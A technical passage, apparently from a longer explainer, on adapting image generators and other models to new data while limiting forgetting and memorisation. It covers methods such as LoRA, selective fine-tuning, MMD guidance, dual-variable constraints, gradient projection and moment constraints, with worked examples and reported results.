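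The same dilution can be a problem with larger datasets. In one of Li and colleagues' methods, each month's data made up an equal share of every update, so by the end less than 1% of the tokens were new. The loss on current months was then 0.034 higher than when half the tokens were new. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the model trained jointly on English and German had a higher loss on German than the model with continued training (1.25 compared with 1.16), even though the jointly trained model had processed more German text. The continued model probably benefited from training mostly on German at the end.

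The obvious correction is to sample the paintings more often. The following table shows the effect over 100,000 steps with 512 images per step:

| Paintings' share of training | Weight of a painting relative to a photograph | Times each painting appears | Times each photograph appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 | 51 | 51 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 5,120 | 51 |
| 10% | 11,111 | 512,000 | 46 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 2,560,000 | 26 |

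Bonnaire and colleagues found in their face experiments that copying began after the network had seen each image about 154,000 times. Their training data came from a single distribution, so this number can't be used as a threshold here, but with a 10% share for the paintings, the count for each painting would be more than three times as high. The photographs may slow memorisation by teaching the network general features, but a network that fit the training data as closely as possible would still copy the paintings.

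A moderate weight might avoid both problems, but finding it requires held-out paintings and several full retraining runs. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* recommends introducing small specialised datasets later in pretraining, when fewer steps remain in which to repeat them. A developer with a saved checkpoint from that stage can resume from it instead of starting again.

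## Does it help to change fewer of the weights?

Changing fewer weights can reduce forgetting, but which weights change can matter as much as how many. A model can still memorise ten images through a small update, and a model that stays mostly frozen may be unable to produce anything very different from its original data. Some methods change no weights, which avoids forgetting entirely.

### Steering a frozen model

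A diffusion model generates an image in many small steps, and *guidance* adds a push to each one. In *MMD Guidance*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Jamali and colleagues (2026) calculate this push from a small set of reference images, typically 50 to 100. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the difference between two sets of samples. It relies on a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two images:

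MMD² = mean k(generated, generated) + mean k(reference, reference) − 2 × mean k(generated, reference)

Each step then becomes

next image = usual denoising step − λ × gradient of MMD²

where λ sets the strength of the guidance. The last term of the MMD pulls the generated images toward the references, and the first term pushes them away from one another.

Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion XL with references in particular styles, such as cats drawn as anime. They measured a Fréchet distance calculated like FID but with features from a different image-recognition network, which makes its values much larger. The distance fell from 1,954 without guidance to 1,806 with 10 references, 1,731 with 50, 1,691 with 100 and 1,674 with 200. Ten references gave about half the improvement that 200 did. Generating 500 images took about 10% longer.

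Because the weights stay the same, turning off the guidance restores the original model exactly. Guidance can also adapt a model better than fine-tuning does. In one experiment, steering a face generator toward people with reading glasses, using 500 references, reduced the distance from 703 to 574, while fine-tuning on the same images raised it to 733. However, the references came from the generator's own training data, so it could already generate such faces and only had to do so more often.

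Other results varied widely. For paintings in the styles of Gustav Klimt and Franz Marc, which are far from Stable Diffusion XL's usual output, the distance fell from 1,988 to 1,564. For bicycles in winter, it fell only from 1,147 to 1,140, even though the tested model had generated the reference pictures from a more specific prompt. The researchers also needed held-out images to choose λ.

A GAN turns each input vector into an image, so another way to leave the weights unchanged is to look for inputs that produce the new kind of image. Mitra, Kyriakakis and colleagues (2026) did this with StyleGAN2, a face generator with about 28 million parameters. An existing network, called an inverter, finds an input that approximately reproduces each new image. A diffusion model with only 440,000 parameters then learns the distribution of these inputs and generates more of them.

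With 217 cartoon faces, this method scored 93% for *precision*, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, but only 7% for *recall*, the share of real images that the generated ones cover. MineGAN, which also searches for suitable inputs but updates the generator, scored 97% and 75%. With ten photographs of babies, the frozen generator reached 99.9% precision and 1.5% recall. The method failed on ukiyo-e, Japanese woodblock prints, because the inverter could not find inputs that reproduced them.

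### Low-rank adaptation

An *adapter* is a small trainable module added to a frozen network. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, applies this idea to individual weight matrices. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, LoRA changes the output to

y = Wx + BAx

W stays frozen, and training changes only A and B. A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is called the rank. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, the numbers of trainable weights are

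full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

LoRA: 8 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 8 = 65,536

LoRA trains two small matrices, A and B, which together have 0.39% as many weights as the matrix they adjust. A reduces the input to eight numbers, and B turns these into a correction to the output, so every correction is a mixture of the same eight patterns. B starts at zero, so training begins with the original model's behaviour.

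LoRA saves more memory than computation. Optimisers such as Adam store two extra numbers for each trainable weight, and LoRA trains far fewer weights. But training still runs the whole network forwards and sends error signals back through it. Ordinary training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and LoRA avoids only about two of them, the ones that compute updates for the frozen weights.

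The owner can store A and B separately and remove them to recover the original model, so forgetting matters only while they are in use.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for training language models on programming and mathematics. At the usual low ranks, LoRA did substantially worse on the new subjects but preserved more of the models' other abilities. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA updates, which may explain part of the difference.

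The gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA can be much larger for image generators. In *Diffusion Tuning*, Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2024) adapted a model trained on ImageNet to eight datasets, including food, birds and cars. Full fine-tuning had an average FID of 14.06, compared with 81.25 for LoRA in an earlier study that they cite. But DiffFit, which trains only 0.12% of the model's weights, averaged 12.21. It used a learning rate ten times higher than usual and adapted carefully chosen parts of the network. LoRA's poor result may therefore be due to its settings as well as the small number of weights it trains.

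### Choosing which weights to change

Selective methods train some of the original weights and freeze the rest. Xiong, Cheng and Fu (2026), in *Source-Prior-Driven Selective Adaptation for Efficient Diffusion Model Finetuning*, look for the weights that matter least to the model's old abilities. They set a group of weights to zero, measure the loss on old data, and adjust the group until zeroing it raises that loss as little as possible. Fine-tuning then changes only the weights in that group. The search needs some old data, but its result can be reused for any new dataset.

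They adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to WikiArt paintings and to anime, comparing their method with three others:

- LoRA.
- DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.
- SaRA, which retrains weights that are close to zero.

Each method had about 21 million trainable weights. The table gives the error on new images as a Kernel Inception Distance (KID), the squared MMD between Inception features, multiplied here by 1,000. It gives the error on old images as an FID. Lower is better for both.

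| Method | WikiArt, new | WikiArt, old | Anime, new | Anime, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 40.45 | 18.93 | 30.01 | 20.64 |
| DoRA | 39.46 | 18.70 | 26.23 | 21.00 |
| SaRA | 25.59 | 33.16 | 30.41 | 90.70 |
| Selected weights | 17.15 | 18.52 | 22.28 | 33.11 |

Training the selected weights gave the best results on both measures for WikiArt. On anime, it led to the most learning but also to more forgetting than LoRA or DoRA. Forgetting varied widely between methods, even though they all trained the same number of weights. With 50 million weights, the difference on anime was even larger, with an old FID of 21.68 for LoRA and 180.93 for SaRA.

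These experiments only partly support the idea that smaller LoRA updates learn less and forget less, because a larger update can learn more without forgetting more. On anime, increasing LoRA from 1.6 million to 21 million trainable weights cut the error on the new data from 63.44 to 30.01 and raised the error on the old data slightly, from 19.94 to 20.64. On WikiArt, increasing it from 1.6 million to 50 million cut the error on the new data from 47.62 to 32.36, while the error on the old data barely changed, from 18.71 to 18.65.

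Removing a weight near zero barely changes it, so testing weights by removing them can miss how sensitive the model is to them. This might explain the anime result. If the old loss has curvature h along a weight w, removing the weight raises the loss by about ½hw², but changing it by Δ raises the loss by about ½hΔ². Suppose that one weight is 0.01 with a curvature of 100, and another is 0.2 with a curvature of 1. Removing them raises the loss by 0.005 and 0.02 respectively, so the test would select the smaller weight for training. But changing each by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 for the smaller weight and 0.005 for the larger one. SaRA selects small weights to train, and the model trained with it forgot the most. Penalties weighted by Fisher information avoid this problem by estimating the sensitivity directly.

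The search also gained little over choosing weights at random. In a test with 12 million trainable weights, the KID on old images was 5.67 for the selected weights and 6.09 for random weights in the same kinds of layer. That gap is small compared with the standard deviations of 3.72 and 4.52. On new images the scores were 20.06 and 20.94. Human raters preferred Xiong and colleagues' images to those of rival methods 71% of the time for the new styles, but only 52% of the time for ordinary subjects.

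### Protecting the steps that transfer best

A method can also train every weight but limit how much the model changes at certain denoising steps. In the last steps, little noise remains, and removing it is much the same task whether the image shows a bird or a car. In the first steps, noise hides almost everything, so the best guess at the clean image is close to the average of the training data, which differs between the old and new distributions.

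Zhong and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model and then letting the original model run the last 10% of the generation steps. The images were as good as those from the fine-tuned model alone, or slightly better. When the original model ran more of the steps, quality eventually fell because it could not generate the new subjects. Fine-tuning had therefore damaged an ability that was still needed for the new task.

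Their remedy, Diff-Tuning, generates images with the original model before training begins and mixes them with the new data. If t runs from 0 for no noise to 1 for pure noise, the loss is the average of

t × (error on new images) + (1 − t) × (error on old model's images)

At t = 0.9, the new images have nine times the weight of the old ones, and at t = 0.1 the weights are reversed. This reduced the average FID over the eight datasets from 14.06 to 11.08. The improvement was large for food (10.93 to 6.05) and negligible for Caltech101, a set of everyday objects (23.84 to 23.69). These scores measure performance only on the new data, so they show that old knowledge can help a model adapt, but not how much of its old ability it keeps.

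Diff-Tuning, which protects the late denoising steps, also helps when fewer weights are trained. On four of the datasets, DiffFit averaged an FID of 13.59 alone and 11.72 with Diff-Tuning. The combination also did better than Diff-Tuning with all the weights trained, which averaged 12.46.

The old model can also show the new one which way to move. In *DogFit*, Bahram, Shateri and Granger (2026) change the target that the model learns to predict during fine-tuning from the true noise ε to

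ε + (w − 1) × (new model's prediction − old model's prediction)

With w above 1, training exaggerates the differences between the new model and the old one. This moves the model away from the old distribution, so the aim is to improve adaptation rather than to reduce forgetting. Average FID over six datasets fell from 19.14 to 12.34 for one type of diffusion model, but only from 11.79 to 10.91 for another, whose FID on faces worsened from 7.63 to 12.44. The method is designed for datasets of more than about 1,000 images, so these results may not hold for ten images.

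### Methods for ten images

Ojha and colleagues adapt a generator to ten images while preserving the variety it had before. They give the same random inputs to the old and new generators. For each generator, they measure how similar one image is to the images from the other inputs, and convert the similarities to probabilities with a softmax. They add the KL divergence between the two generators' probabilities to the loss.

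For example, suppose the old generator's face A has a similarity of 0.9 to face B and 0.1 to face C. The probabilities are then 0.69 and 0.31. If the new generator turns all three inputs into the same painting, both similarities become 1 and both probabilities become 0.5. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is about 0.08, so the loss discourages this collapse. The portraits can look unlike the original faces as long as they differ from one another in a similar pattern.

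DDPM-PA applies a similar penalty to diffusion models. Uni-DAD, the single-stage method of Bahram and colleagues, instead trains the new generator with two teachers: the frozen original model and a copy fine-tuned on the ten new images. The generator's update combines a weighted average of two terms, which move it toward each teacher, with an adversarial loss that compares its images with the real ones. Both terms reduce a reverse KL divergence, so the generator learns from its own images.

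The following table compares these methods with CRDI, which guides the model without changing its weights. All of them start from a model trained on faces and use ten images of the new kind. The scores are FIDs against larger held-out sets.

| Method | Babies | Sunglasses | Painted portraits | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRDI, frozen model | 48.52 | 24.62 | 121.36 | 220.95 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 57.06 | 37.86 | 72.99 | 61.62 |
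| DDPM-PA | 48.92 | 34.75 | – | – |
| Uni-DAD, old teacher only | 47.38 | 22.57 | 72.18 | 199.91 |
| Uni-DAD, both teachers | 45.09 | 24.45 | 58.13 | 55.32 |

The frozen model did better than plain fine-tuning on babies and sunglasses, which are close to its original data, but much worse on cats. Uni-DAD also did badly on cats when its only teacher was the original model. These gaps are probably too large to be explained by the choice of ten images. The result for portraits is less certain, because Bahram and colleagues could not reproduce the FID of 94.86 that CRDI's developers reported.

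FID gives only part of the comparison. DDPM-PA produced the most varied images, with diversity scores of 0.59 for babies and 0.60 for sunglasses, compared with 0.46 and 0.54 for Uni-DAD and 0.32 and 0.48 for plain fine-tuning. On portraits and cats, Uni-DAD had a better FID than plain fine-tuning but less variety. Preserving the variation the old model learned therefore seems most useful when the new images resemble the old ones.

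### Can a small update still memorise?

A low-rank update can have more than enough weights to store ten images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 converts a 512 × 512 image into 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers before adding noise, so ten images amount to 163,840 numbers. A rank-8 LoRA for this model has about 1.6 million trainable weights, almost ten times as many. The update doesn't have to store each image from scratch, because the frozen network can already draw most of what the images contain. This doesn't prove that LoRA will copy its training images, but the small size of the update can't be relied on to prevent copying. As noted earlier, researchers have found more memorisation in larger LoRA updates, so reducing the rank may still help.

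Training only a small number of weights also does not guarantee a small change to the model. Zhong and colleagues found that the squared distance between the old and new weights was 2.42 times as large for DiffFit as for full fine-tuning. They attribute this to DiffFit's high learning rate, and warn that training even 0.12% of the weights can lead to overfitting. However, distance in the weights is an imperfect guide to forgetting, as the earlier example with two weights showed.

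### Are frozen features enough?

The results on cats and woodblock prints suggest that a frozen generator may lack what it needs to produce very different images. Small trainable modules can sometimes overcome this by combining existing features in new ways. The clearest test comes from neural equation solvers, which are not generative models. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 254,909 simulations of air flowing around one family of wing shapes, then adapted it to another family with 1,000 simulations.

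Before adaptation, the network's average error in predicting lift on the new wings was 88% of the average size of the lift, barely better than always predicting zero. The researchers then froze the network and added an adapter with 5% as many parameters. This reduced the error to 0.0412, compared with 0.0537 for a network trained from scratch on the same 1,000 simulations. The adapter achieved 83% of full fine-tuning's improvement over training from scratch. It needed the pretrained features to do this, since the error was 0.1117 when the same adapter was attached to a frozen network with random weights.

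Adjusting only the outputs was not enough, and Pochinapeddi and colleagues report that a difference in output scale did not explain the original error. The adapter could recombine features inside the network, which is not possible when training only the last layer, though a formula can sometimes give the exact solution for that layer. The 83% figure comes from a single set of 1,000 simulations, and the old and new wings obeyed the same modelled physics. These networks make one prediction for each wing and set of flight conditions, so the experiment could not test whether an adapted generator would copy its training samples or lose variety.

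## Can the old distribution be protected by an explicit constraint?

Training can limit forgetting through a penalty or a constraint. A *penalty* adds some measure of the damage to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ:

minimise (loss on new data) + λ × damage

A *constraint* sets the most damage that the owner will accept:

minimise (loss on new data) subject to damage ≤ b

An owner who uses a penalty has to guess λ, train the model, measure the damage and try again. The right λ depends on how strongly the new data conflict with the old. The limit b in a constraint is an amount of damage, so the owner can choose it before training.

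A natural measure of damage is KL(old ‖ model), where "old" is the original model's distribution. If the original model matches the old data exactly, this divergence equals the rise in loss on old data, so capping it at b = 0.1 allows that loss to rise by at most 0.1. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence measured on the new task predicts forgetting. A cap on that divergence would be easier to enforce because it needs no old samples, but it would limit forgetting only indirectly.

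### The best solution is a mixture

Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, write fine-tuning as

minimise KL(new ‖ p) subject to KL(old ‖ p) ≤ b

where p is the distribution of the retrained model. If p can be any distribution, this is a convex problem, which means that every local minimum is a global minimum. The reason is that mixing two distributions never gives a higher divergence than the average of their two divergences. Suppose that half the images in a dataset are photographs and half are paintings. A model that makes 90% photographs and a model that makes 10% photographs both have a divergence of 0.51 from the data. Using each model half the time gives the correct proportions and a divergence of zero. Similarly, if two distributions satisfy the cap, any mixture of them does too.

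To solve the problem, Khalafi and colleagues attach a *dual variable* λ to the constraint and minimise

KL(new ‖ p) + λ [KL(old ‖ p) − b]

For a fixed λ, this is the same as replay with λ old samples for every new one, so the best p is a mixture:

p = (new + λ · old) / (1 + λ)

Because the problem is convex, some value of λ makes this mixture the solution to the original problem with the cap. The proof requires at least one distribution that is strictly below the cap, and the unchanged old model is one for any b above zero.

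If the old and new distributions don't overlap, the cap translates directly into a share of the output. Let β = λ/(1 + λ) be the old share. On any old sample, the mixture's probability is β times the original, so

KL(old ‖ p) = log(1/β) ≤ b, which gives β ≥ e^(−b)

A smaller β improves the fit to the new data, so the best solution sets β to the smallest value the constraint allows, e^(−b). Keeping 90% of the output from the old distribution requires b = −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105.

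| Old share | Cap b | Dual variable λ | Extra loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 9 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.303 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 4.605 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In this idealised case, λ is as easy to interpret as b, since λ = 9 means nine old samples for every new one. λ and b differ once the quality of the old outputs can change, because drift also counts towards the cap. If the old images have drifted by a divergence of 0.05, only 0.055 of the 0.105 cap remains, so the old share has to rise to 95%. If they have drifted by more than 0.105, no share satisfies the cap.

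Such a cap would be extremely strict for a language model, because 0.105 spread over a text of 1,024 tokens is only 0.0001 per token. Bethune and colleagues' scaling formula predicted a rise about 750 times as large for arXiv papers, even with 1% replay. A cap loose enough to permit that much drift would guarantee almost nothing about the old share.

The constraint also doesn't prevent memorisation. With ten paintings as training data, the ideal mixture would still produce good photographs 90% of the time and copy one of the paintings the other 10%.

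### Training with a dual variable

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the algorithm finds it during training. It starts at λ = 0 and alternates between two updates:

1. Train the model for a few steps on the new loss plus λ times the old loss.
2. Measure the old loss and change λ in proportion to the violation: λ ← max(0, λ + η × (old loss − limit)), where η is a step size.

If the model has forgotten more than the cap allows, λ rises and the old data count for more in the next round. If it has forgotten less, λ falls. In the two-mode example with b = 0.105, suppose that λ starts at 1, η is 10 and the model reaches the best mixture in every round. The next three values of λ are 6.9, 7.2 and 7.4, and the old share rises from 50% to 87% and then to 88%. As the violation shrinks, λ rises more slowly toward 9.

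Updating λ costs almost nothing, because training has already computed the losses. Khalafi and colleagues updated it after every two training steps.

For their fine-tuning test, they trained a diffusion model on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, leaving out every 9, and then fine-tuned it on 200 images of 9s. The constrained model had an FID of 25.2, compared with 45.9 for a model fine-tuned without the constraint. They calculated FID by comparing 15,000 generated images with the full dataset of ten digits, so a model that drew only perfect 9s would still score badly. The improvement is therefore mainly evidence that the constrained model kept drawing the other digits.

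The test was small and easy, with simple images and only one new class. The model without the constraint was trained with the same settings, also for 500 passes through the data, and might have done better with fewer. Khalafi and colleagues compared the constraint only with plain fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether it does better than replay or a well-chosen penalty.

They also replaced the constraint with a faster approximation. The exact version compares the old and new models' noise predictions on partly denoised images from the old model. Generating those images during training is slow, so they compared the predictions on random Gaussian noise instead. A diffusion model receives inputs like that only at the start of generation. The test therefore supports keeping the two models' predictions close, but it doesn't show whether a cap of b preserves a share of e^(−b).

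A constraint doesn't remove all the tuning either. The step size η was 100,000 in this test and between 0.05 and 0.1 in others that trained models on datasets with underrepresented classes. In those other tests, the choice of limits also noticeably affected training, so Khalafi and colleagues let the algorithm relax them automatically. FID fell from 15.9 to 13.4 for digits and from 19.6 to 11.6 for faces.

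### Why a network loses convexity

The problem is convex when optimized over all distributions, but training optimizes the weights of a network, and averaging two sets of weights doesn't average the distributions they produce. Suppose the data come from a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and the model generates numbers from a Gaussian with mean w₁w₂ and variance 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit the data perfectly, but their average, (0, 0), gives a mean of 0 and a divergence of 0.5.

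Raising λ still leads to the best dual variable, but the model trained with that λ may not be the best one that satisfies the cap. Khalafi and colleagues prove that this model comes close to the ideal mixture if the network is expressive, learns the score accurately and uses many denoising steps. Their bound is of little use for models of practical size. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels and 1,000 steps, one term in the bound is about 6 million before constants, but the distance it bounds cannot exceed 1.

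### Several constraints at once

An owner may want to protect several abilities, each with its own limit and dual variable. *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning* (Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to combinations of pretrained models and to targets for several rewards.

When a model p is built by limiting its KL divergence from several existing models, the direction of the divergence determines how p combines them. Suppose that one model draws cats and dogs equally often, and another draws dogs and birds equally often. Limiting the forward divergence KL(model i ‖ p) for both gives a mixture with 25% cats, 50% dogs and 25% birds. Limiting the reverse divergence KL(p ‖ model i) gives a weighted product of the two distributions, which contains only dogs. The product is useful for combining attributes, such as a subject and a style.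 It can't combine a model of photographs with a model of paintings if they have no images in common, because every image would have zero probability under at least one of the models.

For rewards, the method looks for the distribution closest to the old model among those whose average rewards reach chosen targets. One experiment fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to improve an image preference score while limiting excessive saturation and contrast. The preference score fell when the three goals had equal weights, but with constraints the model came close to the requested 50% improvement on each goal. Another experiment combined models that each specialised in a different reward. Equal weights reduced some rewards by up to 30%, while the constrained combination improved all of them. Carefully tuned weights might have done better than equal ones, but finding them becomes harder as the number of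 goals grows.

### Constraints on each training step

A cap on old loss applies to the model as a whole. Training can instead check every update before making it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, store a few examples from each old task. At every step, they calculate the gradient g of the new loss and the gradient gₖ of the loss on the stored examples from each old task k. Training moves the weights in the direction −g, so a small step raises the loss on task k if g · gₖ is negative. When that happens, they replace g with the closest vector g̃ that avoids the problem:

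minimise ½‖g − g̃‖² subject to g̃ · gₖ ≥ 0 for every old task k

This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. With a single old task, the solution is a projection:

g̃ = g − [(g · g_old) / ‖g_old‖²] g_old

Take g = (2, −2) and g_old = (1, 3). Their product is 2 − 6 = −4, so the plain step would raise the old loss. Since ‖g_old‖² = 10, the projected gradient is

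g̃ = (2, −2) + 0.4 × (1, 3) = (2.4, −0.8)

and g̃ · g_old = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the plain step lowers the new loss by about 0.80 and raises the old loss by about 0.40. The projected step lowers the new loss by 0.64 and leaves the old loss unchanged to first order. It keeps 80% of the progress.

The number 0.4 is the dual variable. With several old tasks, the solution is g plus a non-negative multiple of each gₖ, so the program needs only one unknown per old task. One network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested had 1,109,240 weights, but with 20 tasks the program never had more than 19 unknowns. The slow part is calculating a gradient for every old task at every step.

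The method was tested on image classifiers. In one experiment, each of 20 tasks used handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, with 1,000 training examples per task. After one pass through the tasks, the projected method averaged 86% accuracy, compared with 53% for plain sequential training and 83% for training on all the data in random order. With five passes per task, plain training fell to 43%, while the projected method reached 89%. A single pass took 135 seconds with the projected method and 11 with plain training.

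A simpler variant, A-GEM, uses one constraint on the average loss over all old tasks. It estimates this average from a random subset of stored examples (*Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, 2019). Because the constraint applies only to the average, an update could raise the loss on one old task if it lowered the loss on another by the same amount.

Projection protects the old loss only when steps are very small, because curvature can raise the loss on larger ones. In the earlier example with two weights, the old loss was ½(100w₁² + w₂²), and training started at its minimum. The old gradient is zero there, so the first step always passes the test. If the new loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 0.2)² and the learning rate is 0.1, that step moves both weights from 0 to 0.02 and raises the old loss from 0 to about 0.02. Enforcing the constraint exactly would keep both weights at zero,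 because the old loss is higher everywhere else.

### When old and new tasks share a solution

*The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) studies a theoretical learner under such a strict constraint. The learner finds every set of weights that minimises the loss on the first task. For each later task, it searches only among the sets it has kept so far and keeps those with the lowest loss on the new task. It never forgets, provided that a single set of weights minimises the loss on all the tasks.

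Suppose a model with two weights fits the old data perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. If the new data require w₁ − w₂ = 0, the learner finds (0.5, 0.5), which fits both. If the new data require w₁ + w₂ = 2, no solution fits both, and the learner keeps all its old solutions without learning anything new.

Finding and storing every solution is currently impossible for a deep network. In linear regression, one solution and the directions that leave the old predictions unchanged are enough to describe every solution. Orthogonal gradient descent keeps only the part of each new gradient that lies in those directions. In the example, it would move only along (1, −1) and reach the shared solution.

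When a shared solution exists, the choice between a penalty and a constraint hardly matters. Peng and colleagues show that minimising any sum of the losses with positive weights then gives the same set of solutions. The weight λ needs to be chosen carefully only when the tasks conflict. Peng and Vidal liken strict constraints on the old losses to giving those losses infinite weight.

An image generator without labels always faces such a conflict, because adding paintings leaves a smaller share for photographs. Khalafi and colleagues' cap has to be above zero, because otherwise an ideal learner would add no paintings. A generator that takes text prompts might satisfy both objectives, because it can represent a different distribution for each prompt, but the conflict returns if the same prompt should now produce something different.

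Peng and colleagues also analyse a relaxed learner that lets the loss on each old task exceed its minimum by a small margin. The margin allows for the difference between a finite sample and the distribution it came from. Their bound on this difference is small only when each task has far more than n log n samples, where n is the number of weights in the model. For a million weights, n log n is about 14 million, so the theory gives no useful guarantee for a task with ten samples.

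*SAMBAR* (2026) also had to relax its constraint. It updates vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and written instructions. It starts with a constraint that keeps all the weights at their previous values, enforced with dual variables. That constraint can be so strong that the model retains the old task but can't learn the new one, so *SAMBAR* constrains weights according to their estimated importance, leaving less important ones freer to change. It needs no demonstrations of earlier tasks.

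### Changing only a few averages

Ten samples can give rough estimates of a few averages, such as the share of portraits with glasses, though they cannot describe a whole distribution. A *moment constraint* fixes such an average. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) gives the example of a language model that should write only about sports and mention a female character in half its texts. Many distributions satisfy these conditions, so the method uses the distribution p that minimizes KL(p ‖ old).

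Let h(x) be a list of features, such as 1 for a portrait with glasses and 0 for one without, and let h* be the list of target averages. The solution is an exponential reweighting of the old model:

p(x) ∝ p_old(x) e^(α · h(x))

where α contains one number per constraint. If the old model draws glasses 10% of the time and the target is 50%, portraits with glasses need nine times their previous weight relative to the others. This gives α = log 9 ≈ 2.20. All portraits with glasses gain by the same factor, so their poses, lighting and expressions keep the same relative frequencies. The formula resembles the one for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, except that the targets determine α.

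With several features, the numbers in α come from a concave maximisation, which is equivalent to a convex minimisation:

maximise α · h* − log average_old[e^(α · h(x))]

The gradient is the target average minus the current average under the reweighted model. *disco* (2023), a software toolkit for this approach, describes how training adjusts each number until the two averages match. The problem has one unknown per constraint, however many weights the network has.

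Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, estimate α from samples of the old model, then fine-tune the network toward the reweighted distribution. They call this the reward method. It worked well in simulations with fewer than ten constraints but usually failed with more than 30, even with 100,000 samples. Reweighting can only combine the samples available, and with 30 yes-or-no features there are about a billion possible combinations. Their alternative, the relax method, doesn't estimate α. It minimises

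‖average_model[h(x)] − h*‖² + λ KL(model ‖ old)

This removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints but moved the model further from the original than necessary. It also brings back a weight λ, which was chosen by trying several values.

They tested both methods on large models. One image generator produced lions in 36% of its wildlife pictures and foxes or wolves in less than 7%. With equal shares of six animals as the target, the relax method reduced the distance from the target from 0.306 to 0.101, but FID worsened from 15.9 to 21.0. About 8% of the images showed animals outside the wildlife class, and some blended two animals. They also adjusted a language model with 9 billion parameters to balance the gender of characters in children's stories. The balance improved for the professions used in training and for four of six others, but worsened for the remaining two.

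Reweighting can't add outputs the old model never produces, and very rare ones are also difficult in practice. With 100 samples per step, both methods removed 80–90% of the error for an output with a probability of 1%, but only about half for one with a probability of 0.1%. Moment constraints therefore suit an owner who wants more of something the model already draws, but they may not be able to teach it a new painter's style.

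### Averages from ten samples

Smith and colleagues chose their targets directly or took them from large datasets. Averages from ten samples are much less reliable. If three of ten new portraits include glasses, the estimated share is 30%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, faced this problem when estimating where birds live from recorded sightings, often a hundred or fewer per species. They replace each exact target with a range:

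|sample average − model average| ≤ β

Here β is the allowed error. If β = 0.15 and three of ten portraits have glasses, any share from 15% to 45% is acceptable. The old model's share is 10%, so the closest acceptable distribution raises it only to 15%. If only one portrait or none has glasses, the range includes 10%, so the model doesn't change. In the convex problem for α, the range becomes a penalty of β|α| for each feature, which tends to set α to exactly zero when the evidence for a change is weak. The squared error in Smith and colleagues' relax method is another relaxation that Dudík and colleagues analyse, so it could also reduce the effect of noise in the targets.

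For n features with values between 0 and 1 and m samples, Dudík and colleagues bound the extra loss from limited data by a multiple of √(log n / m). With 100 features, this factor is 0.68 for ten samples and 0.07 for 1,000. Adding features raises it slowly, to 0.96 for 10,000 features and ten samples, but matching the sample averages exactly becomes risky. In an example from Dudík and colleagues, each feature records whether a measurement, such as temperature, exceeds a threshold. With a threshold at every possible value, a model that matches all the averages assigns positive probability only to values that occur in the sample.

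## When does retraining become a convex problem?

Retraining with a cap on forgetting is a convex problem over distributions, but usually not over a network's weights. It is convex in the weights only if the model's output is linear in the weights being trained and the loss is a convex function of that output. If the loss is also a squared error, as it is for diffusion models, two matrices of fixed size can replace all the old data without changing the solution.

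The output can be nonlinear in the image as long as it is linear in the trainable weights. This is the case when training only the last layer of a network, or when training a linear approximation of the whole network around its current weights.

The last layer of a language model is also linear, but its usual loss is the negative log-probability of the next token. Training only that layer is therefore a convex problem, but the loss is not quadratic, and in general no fixed set of sums can exactly replace the old text.

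### Training only the last layer

Suppose that the frozen part of a diffusion model turns each noisy image into a list of p features, φ, and that the last layer multiplies φ by a matrix W to predict the noise ε. The training loss is

L(W) = Σ ‖ε − Wφ‖²

where the sum runs over all the noisy images. Multiplying out the square gives

L(W) = Σ ‖ε‖² − 2 Tr(WCᵀ) + Tr(WGWᵀ)

with G = Σ φφᵀ and C = Σ εφᵀ

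G is the Gram matrix of the features, and C contains the products of features and targets. The first term doesn't depend on W, so G and C contain everything about the data that affects the choice of W. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which means that WG = C and therefore

W = CG⁻¹

If G has no inverse, a small penalty λ‖W‖² solves the problem by replacing G with G + λI. This is called *ridge regression*.

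Both matrices are sums over samples, so the owner can add new data to them directly:

W = (C_old + C_new)(G_old + G_new)⁻¹

The updated last layer is exactly the one that training it on all the old and new data together would produce. *Online Analytic Exemplar-Free Continual Learning with Large Models* (Zhuang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same property to update a classifier of driving images without storing any of them. The owner must compute the sums over the old data while those data still exist. Full retraining would give a different result because it would also change the frozen layers.

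The last layer of a large image generator is a very small part of the model. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this layer computes four numbers at each position from 320 channels in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood. It has 2,880 input features and about 11,500 weights, out of roughly 860 million in the denoising network.

### Updating one sample at a time

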